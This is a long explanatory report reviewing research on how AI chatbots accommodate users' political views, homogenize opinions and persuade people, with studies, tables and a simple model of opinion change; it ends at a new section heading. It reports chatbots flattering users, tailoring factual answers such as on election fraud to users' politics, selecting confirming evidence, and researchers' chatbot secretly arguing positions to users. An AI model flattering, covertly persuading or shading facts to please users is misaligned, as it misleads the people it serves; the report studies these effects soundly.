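In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) at the State University of Campinas in Brazil asked 21 models how strongly they agreed with statements about Brazilian politics, arranged in 56 opposing pairs. The researchers gave the models no information about the user in some runs and, in others, only one sentence saying that the user identified with the left or with the right.

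Across 47,376 responses, all 21 models shifted toward the user's declared side. With no information about the user, 20 of them scored left of the midpoint of the researchers' scale, but the vast majority crossed to the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security and smaller on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Larger models did not shift more than smaller ones, although earlier research had linked size to sycophancy.

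There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Each model had to choose one of five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," and the prompt described only the user's politics. Some models may have treated that description as a hint to answer as the user would. The ranking of models can also mislead, because a small shift doesn't always reflect steady views. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, but it agreed with over 90% of statements whatever the user's politics, including both sides of nearly every pair, so it had little room to shift.

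In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, says that companies pay much more attention to factual errors than to models adapting to a user's views. He doesn't expect quick improvement, and suggests that users ask for the arguments on both sides.

Political scientists at Vanderbilt University ran a more elaborate audit. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play the user while ChatGPT or Grok answered. The simulated users ranged from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment left-wing one. They argued about immigration, vaccines or elections in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without explicitly stating their ideology. Each was instructed to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation with one codeword to report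 success or another to give up.

*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, most strongly with users who held extreme views. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. Confrontational users got more agreement than polite ones, even though the confrontational users almost never conceded anything.

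A high rate of agreement is by itself weak evidence of pandering. The centrist user believed that vaccines are broadly safe and that claims of widespread election fraud lack evidence, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same default answer would probably also have agreed with that user. The chatbot's answers after the arguments are more informative, because the researchers then asked it the same factual questions in every conversation.

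One question was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear no to centrist and liberal users more than 85% of the time, but only 60–70% of the time to users on the far right. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the far right. The other answers mostly didn't endorse the claim, but typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers didn't vary systematically with users' politics on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

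### Which systems agree, and with whom

Companies have handled contested questions quite differently. Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 conversations with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed an opinion on the topic in small talk, asked the question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda recorded whether the system took a position at all, as well as which position it took. On abortion, four of the systems behaved like this:

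| System | Whom it gives a position to | Does the position follow the user's politics? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Most users | Yes, for liberals and conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Only some users | Yes for conservatives, while liberals get centrist answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Strongly conservative users 35% of the time, and almost nobody else | No |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Almost nobody | It takes too few positions to tell |

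One chatbot may therefore agree with a conservative who asks about abortion while another refuses to answer, which gives people a political reason to choose between them. A chatbot can also treat people unequally without flattering anyone. Claude gives strong conservatives more answers but doesn't side with them.

All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This suggests that a system that holds back on abortion could adapt to the user there too, but that its developer has decided it shouldn't. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave everyone the same firm answer. The exception, Grok, accommodated climate skeptics. Grok also adapted to the user on gun control, a subject the user had not brought up before.

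Averages can hide these differences. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses everybody scores 5, because researchers usually record a refusal as the midpoint. A system that gives everyone a balanced answer also scores 5, as does one whose answers average 9 for liberals and 1 for conservatives. A test of the default answer alone would rate all three as neutral. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodates only conservatives. Findings about a particular product can therefore go out of date within months.

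### Why simulated users get larger effects

The persona audits and the Princeton result are compatible, because the persona audits push chatbots much harder to agree with users. Soares and colleagues told the model the user's politics directly, and Bisbee and colleagues' simulated users made theirs obvious throughout whole conversations. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT had to rely on a person's past conversations, and many people may never have discussed politics with it.

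Arguing for an opinion, which the Princeton participants did not do, also has a large effect on sycophancy. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared models' behavior on 38 topics when a user asked for an opinion and when a user argued for one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 13 topics when the user asked and on 36 when the user argued.

Extreme users make the effects even larger. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because their simulated users were programs with written instructions to be, for example, a populist activist, and expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

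Finally, the studies measure different things. When a model must choose between "agree" and "disagree", a slight lean can flip its answer, while the same lean might add one sentence to an answer of several paragraphs about tariffs. A rate of agreement in conversations also can't be converted into standard deviations of slant, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared across these studies.

The Princeton figure is the better guide for the typical person who asks a short question about a Senate race. The persona audits are more relevant to someone who spends an evening arguing with a chatbot about immigration. Such people may be a small minority, but they are more likely to hold strong views already.

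Even a large slant wouldn't prove that chatbots drive the parties apart, because an answer can favor a Republican's views and still be more moderate than what that person already believes. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure how people's beliefs change after they read the answers.

### How agreement could make people certain

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes on four polarized political issues more extreme and more certain, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). People also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average" after the conversations. They judged the chatbot's answers to be of higher quality and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to provide more sycophantic answers.

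In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes. Versions that the researchers had made explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, did shift attitudes, but only sometimes.

A chatbot's agreement may make people more certain because they enjoy hearing that they are right. Batista and Griffiths argue that it could have the same effect even on a perfectly rational person who doesn't realize how the chatbot chooses its evidence.

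Two users might disagree mildly about a claim, with one thinking there is a 60% chance it is true and the other a 40% chance. Their *odds*, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, are 60/40, or 1.5, for the first user and 40/60, or about 0.67, for the second. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

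A sycophantic chatbot now shows each user five pieces of evidence picked to suit them. The first user takes each piece as doubling the odds that the claim is true, and the second takes each as doubling the odds that it is false. Here is how confident each is that the claim is true:

| Pieces of evidence seen | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
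| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, so the first user's odds rise from 1.5 to 48, a 98% chance. The second user's odds fall to 1 to 48, a 2% chance. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 96, whether the claim is true or false.

Every piece of evidence could be accurate, but each user is mistaken about how the chatbot selected it. If a chatbot will find five supporting facts for whatever a user believes, the user is as likely to hear five supporting facts when wrong as when right. Hearing them should therefore not change how confident the user is in the belief.

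Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result, that a chatbot can split people with identical beliefs into two confident camps without changing their average belief. Imagine 100 people who all think that a claim is 60% likely. Sixty present it to a chatbot as true and forty as false, and the chatbot gives each person the sort of evidence they would find if they were right. Eventually, sixty people are almost sure that the claim is true and forty are almost sure that it is false. Average confidence is still 60%, because the group as a whole received exactly the mix of evidence that people with those beliefs would have expected. If the chatbot had drawn its evidence from the world as it is, all 100 would have moved toward the truth.

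An experiment with 557 people tested part of this using a puzzle from psychology. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two." After each guess, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave another example that fitted the true rule. An example such as 8-10-12 also fits "increases by two," so it seems to confirm that guess, while 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

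| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to be flattering | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 did about as badly as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a comparable amount. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the version that praised people did no worse than the ordinary one. The choice of examples probably did the harm. The experiment best supports the theory in settings where participants can't check anything for themselves and have no reason to suspect the chatbot. It also used a rule about even numbers, which has no bearing on people's politics.

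### Do people see through it?

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite of what the odds example predicts. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, most of them standard in economics, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

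The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they would have without it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. A version instructed to be much more sycophantic brought people together less, but even it didn't drive them apart relative to no chatbot.

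Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that people allow for flattery. Someone who expects a chatbot to give five arguments for their side, but hears three for and two against, has reason to be less sure of their view. The users in the odds example, by contrast, take every argument at face value and hear only arguments for their own side. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. The chatbot also supplied useful information, improving accuracy by 0.12 SD on questions with a correct answer.

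A theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, models an AI that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and making the user feel good about the answer. In the model, users who underestimate how much the AI's answers are slanted to please them mistake political accommodation for information. Users who understand the slant can correct for it because it is predictable, but they still learn less than they would from a frank adviser, because the AI's answers change less when the facts change.

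It isn't clear how far the results on economic decisions carry over to politics. People may have less practice at discounting a chatbot's account of immigration than its advice about investments, and they rarely find out afterward whether their political opinion was right. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even on questions with no correct answer. Batista and Griffiths found rising confidence too, so the two experiments differ mainly on whether that confidence was justified.

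The evidence also conflicts on whether companies have a commercial incentive to make chatbots more sycophantic. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study preferred sycophantic answers, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current products may already be about as agreeable as users want. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

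### Adapting the message but not the facts

A chatbot can personalize an answer without agreeing with the user. It can adapt its explanation to each person while telling everyone the same thing, as a good doctor does with patients.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation. Two thirds of the statements were false. Some participants then saw the views of three others, while the rest saw the views of two others and a message from a bot. Everyone could then revise their ratings.

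The bot had the correct answer for each statement. It predicted which news outlets and what style of argument would appeal to the person, searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets across the political spectrum, and wrote a message to suit them. A conservative and a liberal could therefore read quite different messages supporting the same conclusion.

People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for people who saw only other participants' views. One table in the paper swaps these figures, but the text is clear about which group moved further. Participants could also choose whom to follow in the next round. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and those in the bot's group chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs, even when the researchers left the bot out of the calculation.

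This shows that a personalized message can correct people, but not that personalization helped, because no group saw an accurate message that wasn't personalized. The bot also had an advantage over ChatGPT because the researchers had given it the right answers, which may not exist for issues like abortion or gun control.

A bot like this is the reverse of a filter bubble, because it uses information about each person to lead them all to the same belief. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious version could spread falsehoods in the same way. A bot built in good faith could also spread a factual error, presenting it to each person in the form most likely to convince them.

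## Do shared models pull people toward the same views?

Even a chatbot that knows nothing about its users can lead them all to the same belief if it gives them the same answer and they believe it. The leading chatbots give rather similar answers by default, and most of the evidence suggests that these answers pull people together more than they push them apart. The strength of this effect is much less certain. A chatbot can change someone's mind in one conversation about politics, but people rarely have such conversations, and when a chatbot argued a case in passing for eight weeks, its users' views hardly changed.

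### Why default answers are alike

The text that rival companies' models are all trained on isn't a fair sample of what people think. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research from linguistics, psychology and computer science in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, and conclude that models reflect the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations more than those of anyone else. They also blame the training method, because a model that learns by predicting the next word learns to favor common continuations of a text over rare ones.

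Training on human ratings can narrow the range of answers further. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of writers in the training text give one answer to a question, 30% give a second and 10% give a third. A model that only imitated the text would give the answers in about those proportions, so 40% of users would get a minority answer. Now suppose that raters slightly prefer the common answer, and that training on their ratings makes it four times as likely relative to the others. Then only 14% of users would get a minority answer. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training does reduce variety in style and expression. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, it should also push rival chatbots toward the same answers.

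Dan Williams, the philosopher Matthews quotes, argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to keep those answers accurate and inoffensive. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that these companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and that partisan or misleading answers would make the product worse. False answers can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) similarly argues that social media companies don't have the same economic incentive to spread accurate information as AI companies do.

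This argument is stronger for facts than for values. A bank that pays for a model needs accurate answers about interest rates, but has no particular reason to care how the model answers questions about abortion.

### How similar are the answers?

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, found that six chatbots shared a leaning toward the status quo. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas and asked about each one twice, changing only which option was already in place. In one, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against the pause, but when the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

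The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and collected 28,800 answers. The chatbots recommended going ahead with a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot accounted for just 6.2% of the variation, so switching to a rival product wouldn't have helped the staffer much. Two newer models showed the same pattern, but the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

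A shared leaning of this kind doesn't necessarily make the world more uniform. If officials in two states ask chatbots about the turbines, and only one state has the pause, that state's official will probably hear that it should stay, and the other will probably hear that it isn't worth introducing. The chatbots treat both officials alike, but the states stay different, and each becomes a little less likely to change course.

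In a much larger study, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different things a chatbot says about a topic. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about...". They used another model to break the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and then grouped claims that meant the same thing.

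Counting the groups would be misleading, because a claim that turns up once in a million responses would count as much as one that turns up in half of them. The researchers therefore used a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If a chatbot makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, its diversity drops to 1.8, slightly less than if it made only two claims equally often.

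Every system had lower diversity than a set of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic. The most diverse system, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while the search results scored 3,110, about 19% more. Letting a model use search results while writing raised its diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more and so repeat the same wording and facts.

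The claims also came disproportionately from English sources. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia's coverage of the same subjects in English and in a local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local version significantly more for any. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country will therefore tend to get English speakers' account of it.

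There are some reasons not to be too pessimistic about this. Diversity had risen over three years in most of the model families, with the biggest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. The comparison with search is also somewhat unfair to chatbots as a guide to what people learn, because few people read 40 web pages on a topic like the Berlin Wall. If most people read only the top two results, they were already getting fairly similar information from search. The measure also counts varied claims whether or not they are true, so a chatbot could raise its score by making things up.

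Newer models still have this problem. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) looked only at valid answers, so that errors wouldn't count as diversity. They found that leading models often choose from a small set of standard answers even when a great many others would be just as good.

Neither study of variety compares one company's answers with another's. Someone who asked five chatbots might get more variety than any one of them offers, though the turbine result suggests this wouldn't always work.

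### Do chatbots spread expert opinion?

If most people hear similar answers, it matters whose views those answers contain. Williams thinks they are mostly the views of experts. In his March 3, 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he argues that chatbots "technocratise" information, meaning that they return to experts the influence that social media gave to popular opinion.

Williams compares this with an old proposal by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Lippmann thought the modern world was too big for citizens to understand from experience, and wanted "intelligence bureaus" to gather the facts and explain them. Governments built something like this after the Second World War, with larger civil services and science agencies, while journalism became more professional. Williams thinks AI companies are now building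 another version by accident while trying to make money.

Williams expects chatbots to be better at this than human experts. A scientist can't answer every question a worried parent has about vaccines, but a chatbot can go through them one at a time for as long as the parent likes. It can also disagree politely. People sometimes reject what an expert says because they feel looked down on, and Williams thinks a chatbot is less likely to provoke that reaction.

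According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. He also warns that experts are often biased or wrong, and that spreading their views more effectively may reduce the variety of views in society. Roper adds that models sometimes misstate what experts think, because they also learn from the prejudices in their training data. Roper also says that a few AI companies would replace the old gatekeepers.

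A chatbot that repeats expert opinion would make people more moderate on some issues, but not necessarily on all of them. For example, most economists think rent control does more harm than good, while many voters like it, so a chatbot that faithfully reported what economists think would be some distance from the middle of public opinion. Expert views can therefore lead people to agree on a position that few of them held at first.

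### A test with simulated users

Later the same month, John Burn-Murdoch tried to test Williams's idea in a Financial Times column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of people's answers to questions about policy and society to build simulated users with realistic political views, had them discuss politics with the main chatbots, and estimated where their opinions would end up. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the survey answers as data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

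All the chatbots nudged the simulated users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled toward the center-right, which moved most users to the right but hardline conservatives to the left. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled about as strongly toward the center-left. On average, hardliners on both sides still moved toward the center when the chatbot had information about their politics. The results accounted for supporters of different parties preferring different chatbots.

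James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, severely criticized the test in UnHerd (2026). He pointed out that the "users" were themselves language models, and nobody has established that a model changes its stated view for the same reasons as a person. More seriously, the test didn't measure whether even these simulated users changed their views. By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch averaged each user's opening opinion with the chatbot's response, giving 80% of the weight to the user and 20% to the chatbot. Burn-Murdoch justified this with a study in *Science* about AI persuasion. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, so it doesn't support a general assumption that users move a fifth of the way toward whatever a chatbot says.

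He is right that the 20% is an assumption, but it affects only the size of the result. If a user at 10 on a scale from −10 to 10 gets an answer at 4, the user ends up at 8.8 with a weight of 20% on the answer and at 9.7 with a weight of 5%. The user becomes more moderate in both cases. The result would reverse only if the chatbots' answers were more extreme than their users' opinions, and Burn-Murdoch found that on average they weren't.

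The method also nearly guarantees part of the result. A user who starts at the end of the scale has no room to move outward, so any answer short of the same extreme will count as moderating. The finding would be more impressive if it also held for ordinary partisans at, say, 4 or 5, who could move either way.

Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That seems too harsh, since Burn-Murdoch reports that his results hold after accounting for it. But the simulated users may have given the chatbots less to agree with than a real person would over months of conversation, and they couldn't show how a real person would react. The test is therefore moderately good evidence about what chatbots say to people with different views, but not about how much those people's views shift in response.

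The social media half of Burn-Murdoch's contrast can also be disputed. From Arse to Elbow (2026), a British political blog, argues that social media amplified polarization but didn't cause it, and that newspapers and television channels have amplified it more consistently. This fits reasonably well with the finding that X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts than they saw from the accounts they followed.

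### When answers bring people together

Whether a chatbot pulls people toward the same views depends on how much it tailors its answers to each person. A simple rule illustrates this precisely, though it leaves out a lot.

Put opinions on a line. Let *D* be the chatbot's default answer and *x* the user's opinion, so the user starts at a distance of *x* − *D* from the default. The chatbot adapts its answer by a share *s* of that distance:

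answer = *D* + *s*(*x* − *D*)

If *s* is 0, everyone gets the default. If *s* is 1, each user gets their own opinion back. The user then moves a fraction *w* of the way from their opinion to the answer:

new opinion = *x* + *w*(answer − *x*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

new opinion − *D* = (*x* − *D*) × [1 − *w*(1 − *s*)]

So each conversation multiplies the user's distance from the default by 1 − *w*(1 − *s*). If everyone has the same *w* and *s*, the variance of opinion is multiplied by the square of that number. Here are some results with *w* = 0.2, the weight that Burn-Murdoch assumed:

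| *s* | What the user hears | Distance from the default is multiplied by | Variance is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The default answer | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | An answer halfway between the default and their own view | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Their own view | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | A more extreme version of their own view | 1.1 | 1.21 |

Opinions converge whenever *s* is below 1, even if the chatbot is quite sycophantic. They spread out only if *s* is above 1, when the chatbot gives people answers more extreme than their own views. This is probably the main reason audits of sycophancy sound more alarming than experiments that measure what people believe afterward.

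In practice, the value of *s* depends on what the user asks for. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models argued either side of an issue almost equally well when users asked them to make the case for it. When users instead asked for advice on a real decision, their stated preferences influenced the answer less, while the models' own opinions influenced it about as much as before. So *s* should be near 1 or higher for someone who wants help writing a speech, and lower for someone who wants to know what to do.

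The small slant that the Princeton researchers measured in real ChatGPT accounts and the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also suggest that *s* is usually well below 1. But the results from Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot suggest that *s* can exceed 1, at least when researchers try to make it happen.

The rule also shows what happens to average opinion. Suppose the public rates rent control 60 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot's default answer is 30. With *w* = 0.2 and *s* = 0, the average falls to 54. People's views have become more alike and moved toward the chatbot's position, as Williams's thesis predicts. A chatbot whose default was 90 would make their views just as alike but raise the average to 66.

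Both *w* and *s* vary from person to person. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots accommodated users with extreme views the most, so *s* may be above 1 for a small number of extremists and below 1 for everybody else. Variety would then fall across most of the population while the extremists moved further away, and a measure of total variance could easily miss their movement.

The rule doesn't cover growing certainty, just as it didn't in the example with six people. Batista and Griffiths' work suggests that users may become surer of themselves. If they do, they might then give less weight to anyone who later disagrees with them, including another chatbot.

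### What one conversation can do

The rule doesn't specify the size of *w*, which is a question about people rather than chatbots. Experiments with single conversations suggest that it can be large. Talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials, according to a review that *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites as a benchmark for its own results. That is a large change for beliefs that many people had thought almost impossible to shift.

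Chatbots can also make people more moderate when instructed to do so. For *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) recruited 811 Americans in December 2024 and asked how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Each participant then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for six minutes. For one group, the chatbot had instructions to move people toward 4 (keep support at its current level) and fact-checked arguments to use on people from each side. In the rule's terms, this chatbot has *s* = 0 and a default of 4.

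It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group, and worked equally well on liberals and conservatives. The effect was still significant a month later, when Walter contacted the participants again under a different account name so they wouldn't connect the two surveys.

The comparison probably overstates the chatbot's effect, though. Walter describes the control group's bot as neutral, but it was sycophantic, with instructions to make sure that people felt "validated in their opinions" and left more confident in them. Some of the 20 points may come from the control bot maintaining people's views, or even making them more extreme, when an ordinary conversation might have softened them.

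Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests there was nothing special about the AI. Some of its 838 participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to another person who could earn a dollar for persuading them, and some just read a list of the same arguments. Polarization fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but enjoyment didn't predict whether they changed their minds, while learning something new and trusting the source did. The experiment compared people's opinions before and after but had no group that received nothing, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Walter had excluded everyone who started in the middle, and people who give a slightly careless answer near one end of a scale will often give a more moderate one the next time.

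Affective polarization can fall without anybody changing their mind about policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The chatbot had the biggest effect when it presented itself as a member of the other party but agreed with the participant. These participants showed about 11% less affective polarization than people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party, mostly because they felt warmer toward their opponents. They also thought the two parties disagreed less about the issue.

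When a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed, it also reduced the gap in warmth, but largely by making people feel colder toward their own side. Participants' positions on the issue didn't change noticeably in either case. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. Ordinary chatbots don't claim to belong to a party, so Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence of what makes people dislike each other than of how asking ChatGPT about tariffs affects them.

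People can find an adviser convincing without acting on its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026) asked people to decide how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and stated an opinion more often. Yet donations were much the same in all three groups.

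### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation that most of them would never have started. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. They asked partly because, in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could presumably do so more subtly.

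The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could provide a document describing their preferences, so that the new chatbot would seem familiar. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 participants entered the main experiment. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks.

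The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a discussion of personal finances or AI and jobs. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical persuasion experiment.

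| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for, or opposition to, $1,500 a month for everyone | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The first effect is small and barely statistically significant, and the 1 percentage point effect is not significant. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

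These results give a rough idea of *w*. Suppose someone supports basic income at 4 on the five-point scale and hears arguments for a position of 1. The overt conversation would move this person 0.49 points across the 3-point gap, so *w* is about 0.16, close to the 20% that Burn-Murdoch assumed. Eight weeks of covert argument would move the same person 0.05 points, so *w* is less than 0.02. With *s* = 0, a value of 0.02 would reduce the variance of opinion by only about 4%. Both positions in this example are invented, so these estimates are only orders of magnitude. Burn-Murdoch's 20% may be fairly realistic for people who argue about politics with a chatbot, but roughly ten times too high for people who use one to plan a trip.

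The covert argument failed partly because the chatbot seldom made it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on so many everyday subjects, but after five weeks only a third of participants in the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news stories and topic suggestions to the platform to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it. Other topics would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

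Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people whom the chatbot reached because of its secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. A couple of sentences in an answer about household budgets may be too weak to change an opinion. The effect was larger, at about 0.1 SD, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. This suggests that some of the persuasion wore off quickly, though those people may also have differed in other ways.

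The models could persuade people. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, and about 0.1 SD of that remained three weeks later. The difference was that participants in the earlier test were talking about the subject.

Even the restrained version of the covert argument made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more customers.

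### Why the experiment limits both worries

A chatbot can flatter people's political views, or give everyone the same ones, only if they talk to it about politics, and most conversations are about other things. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. The people who do bring up politics also tend to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

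Flattery can probably influence people a bit more than these results imply. The covert chatbot always argued against what people thought, and people may accept arguments on their own side more readily. Velez and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that quietly agreed with everyone for eight weeks. Such an experiment might find little change in people's positions but a noticeable rise in their confidence.

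The experiment leaves a larger gap in the evidence on shared default answers, much like the gap left by the experiments on feeds. Everyone in the comparison group also used a chatbot with its ordinary default answers for all eight weeks, so comparing the groups would cancel out any slow pull from those answers.

Default answers also reach people differently from covert arguments. A user who asks what tariffs do has raised the subject, wants to know and will probably read the whole reply, so the exchange is closer to the overt conversation than to a stray remark about basic income. The reply usually isn't an attempt to persuade, so it doesn't feel like one. A default can also lean the same way on hundreds of subjects, while the experiment covered only one.

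Small effects could add up if they last. Suppose that default answers reduced everyone's distance from the default by 1% a month. Over eight weeks, someone who started 1 SD away would move about 0.02 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. After ten years, the distance would have fallen by 70%. That calculation assumes that nothing pulls people back, but friends, churches, newspapers and their own experiences also influence them, and the persuasive effects in these experiments mostly shrank within weeks. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers would need a comparison group that went without chatbots for years. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so the people willing to join that group would not be typical.

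## Could political groups come to rely on rival AI systems?

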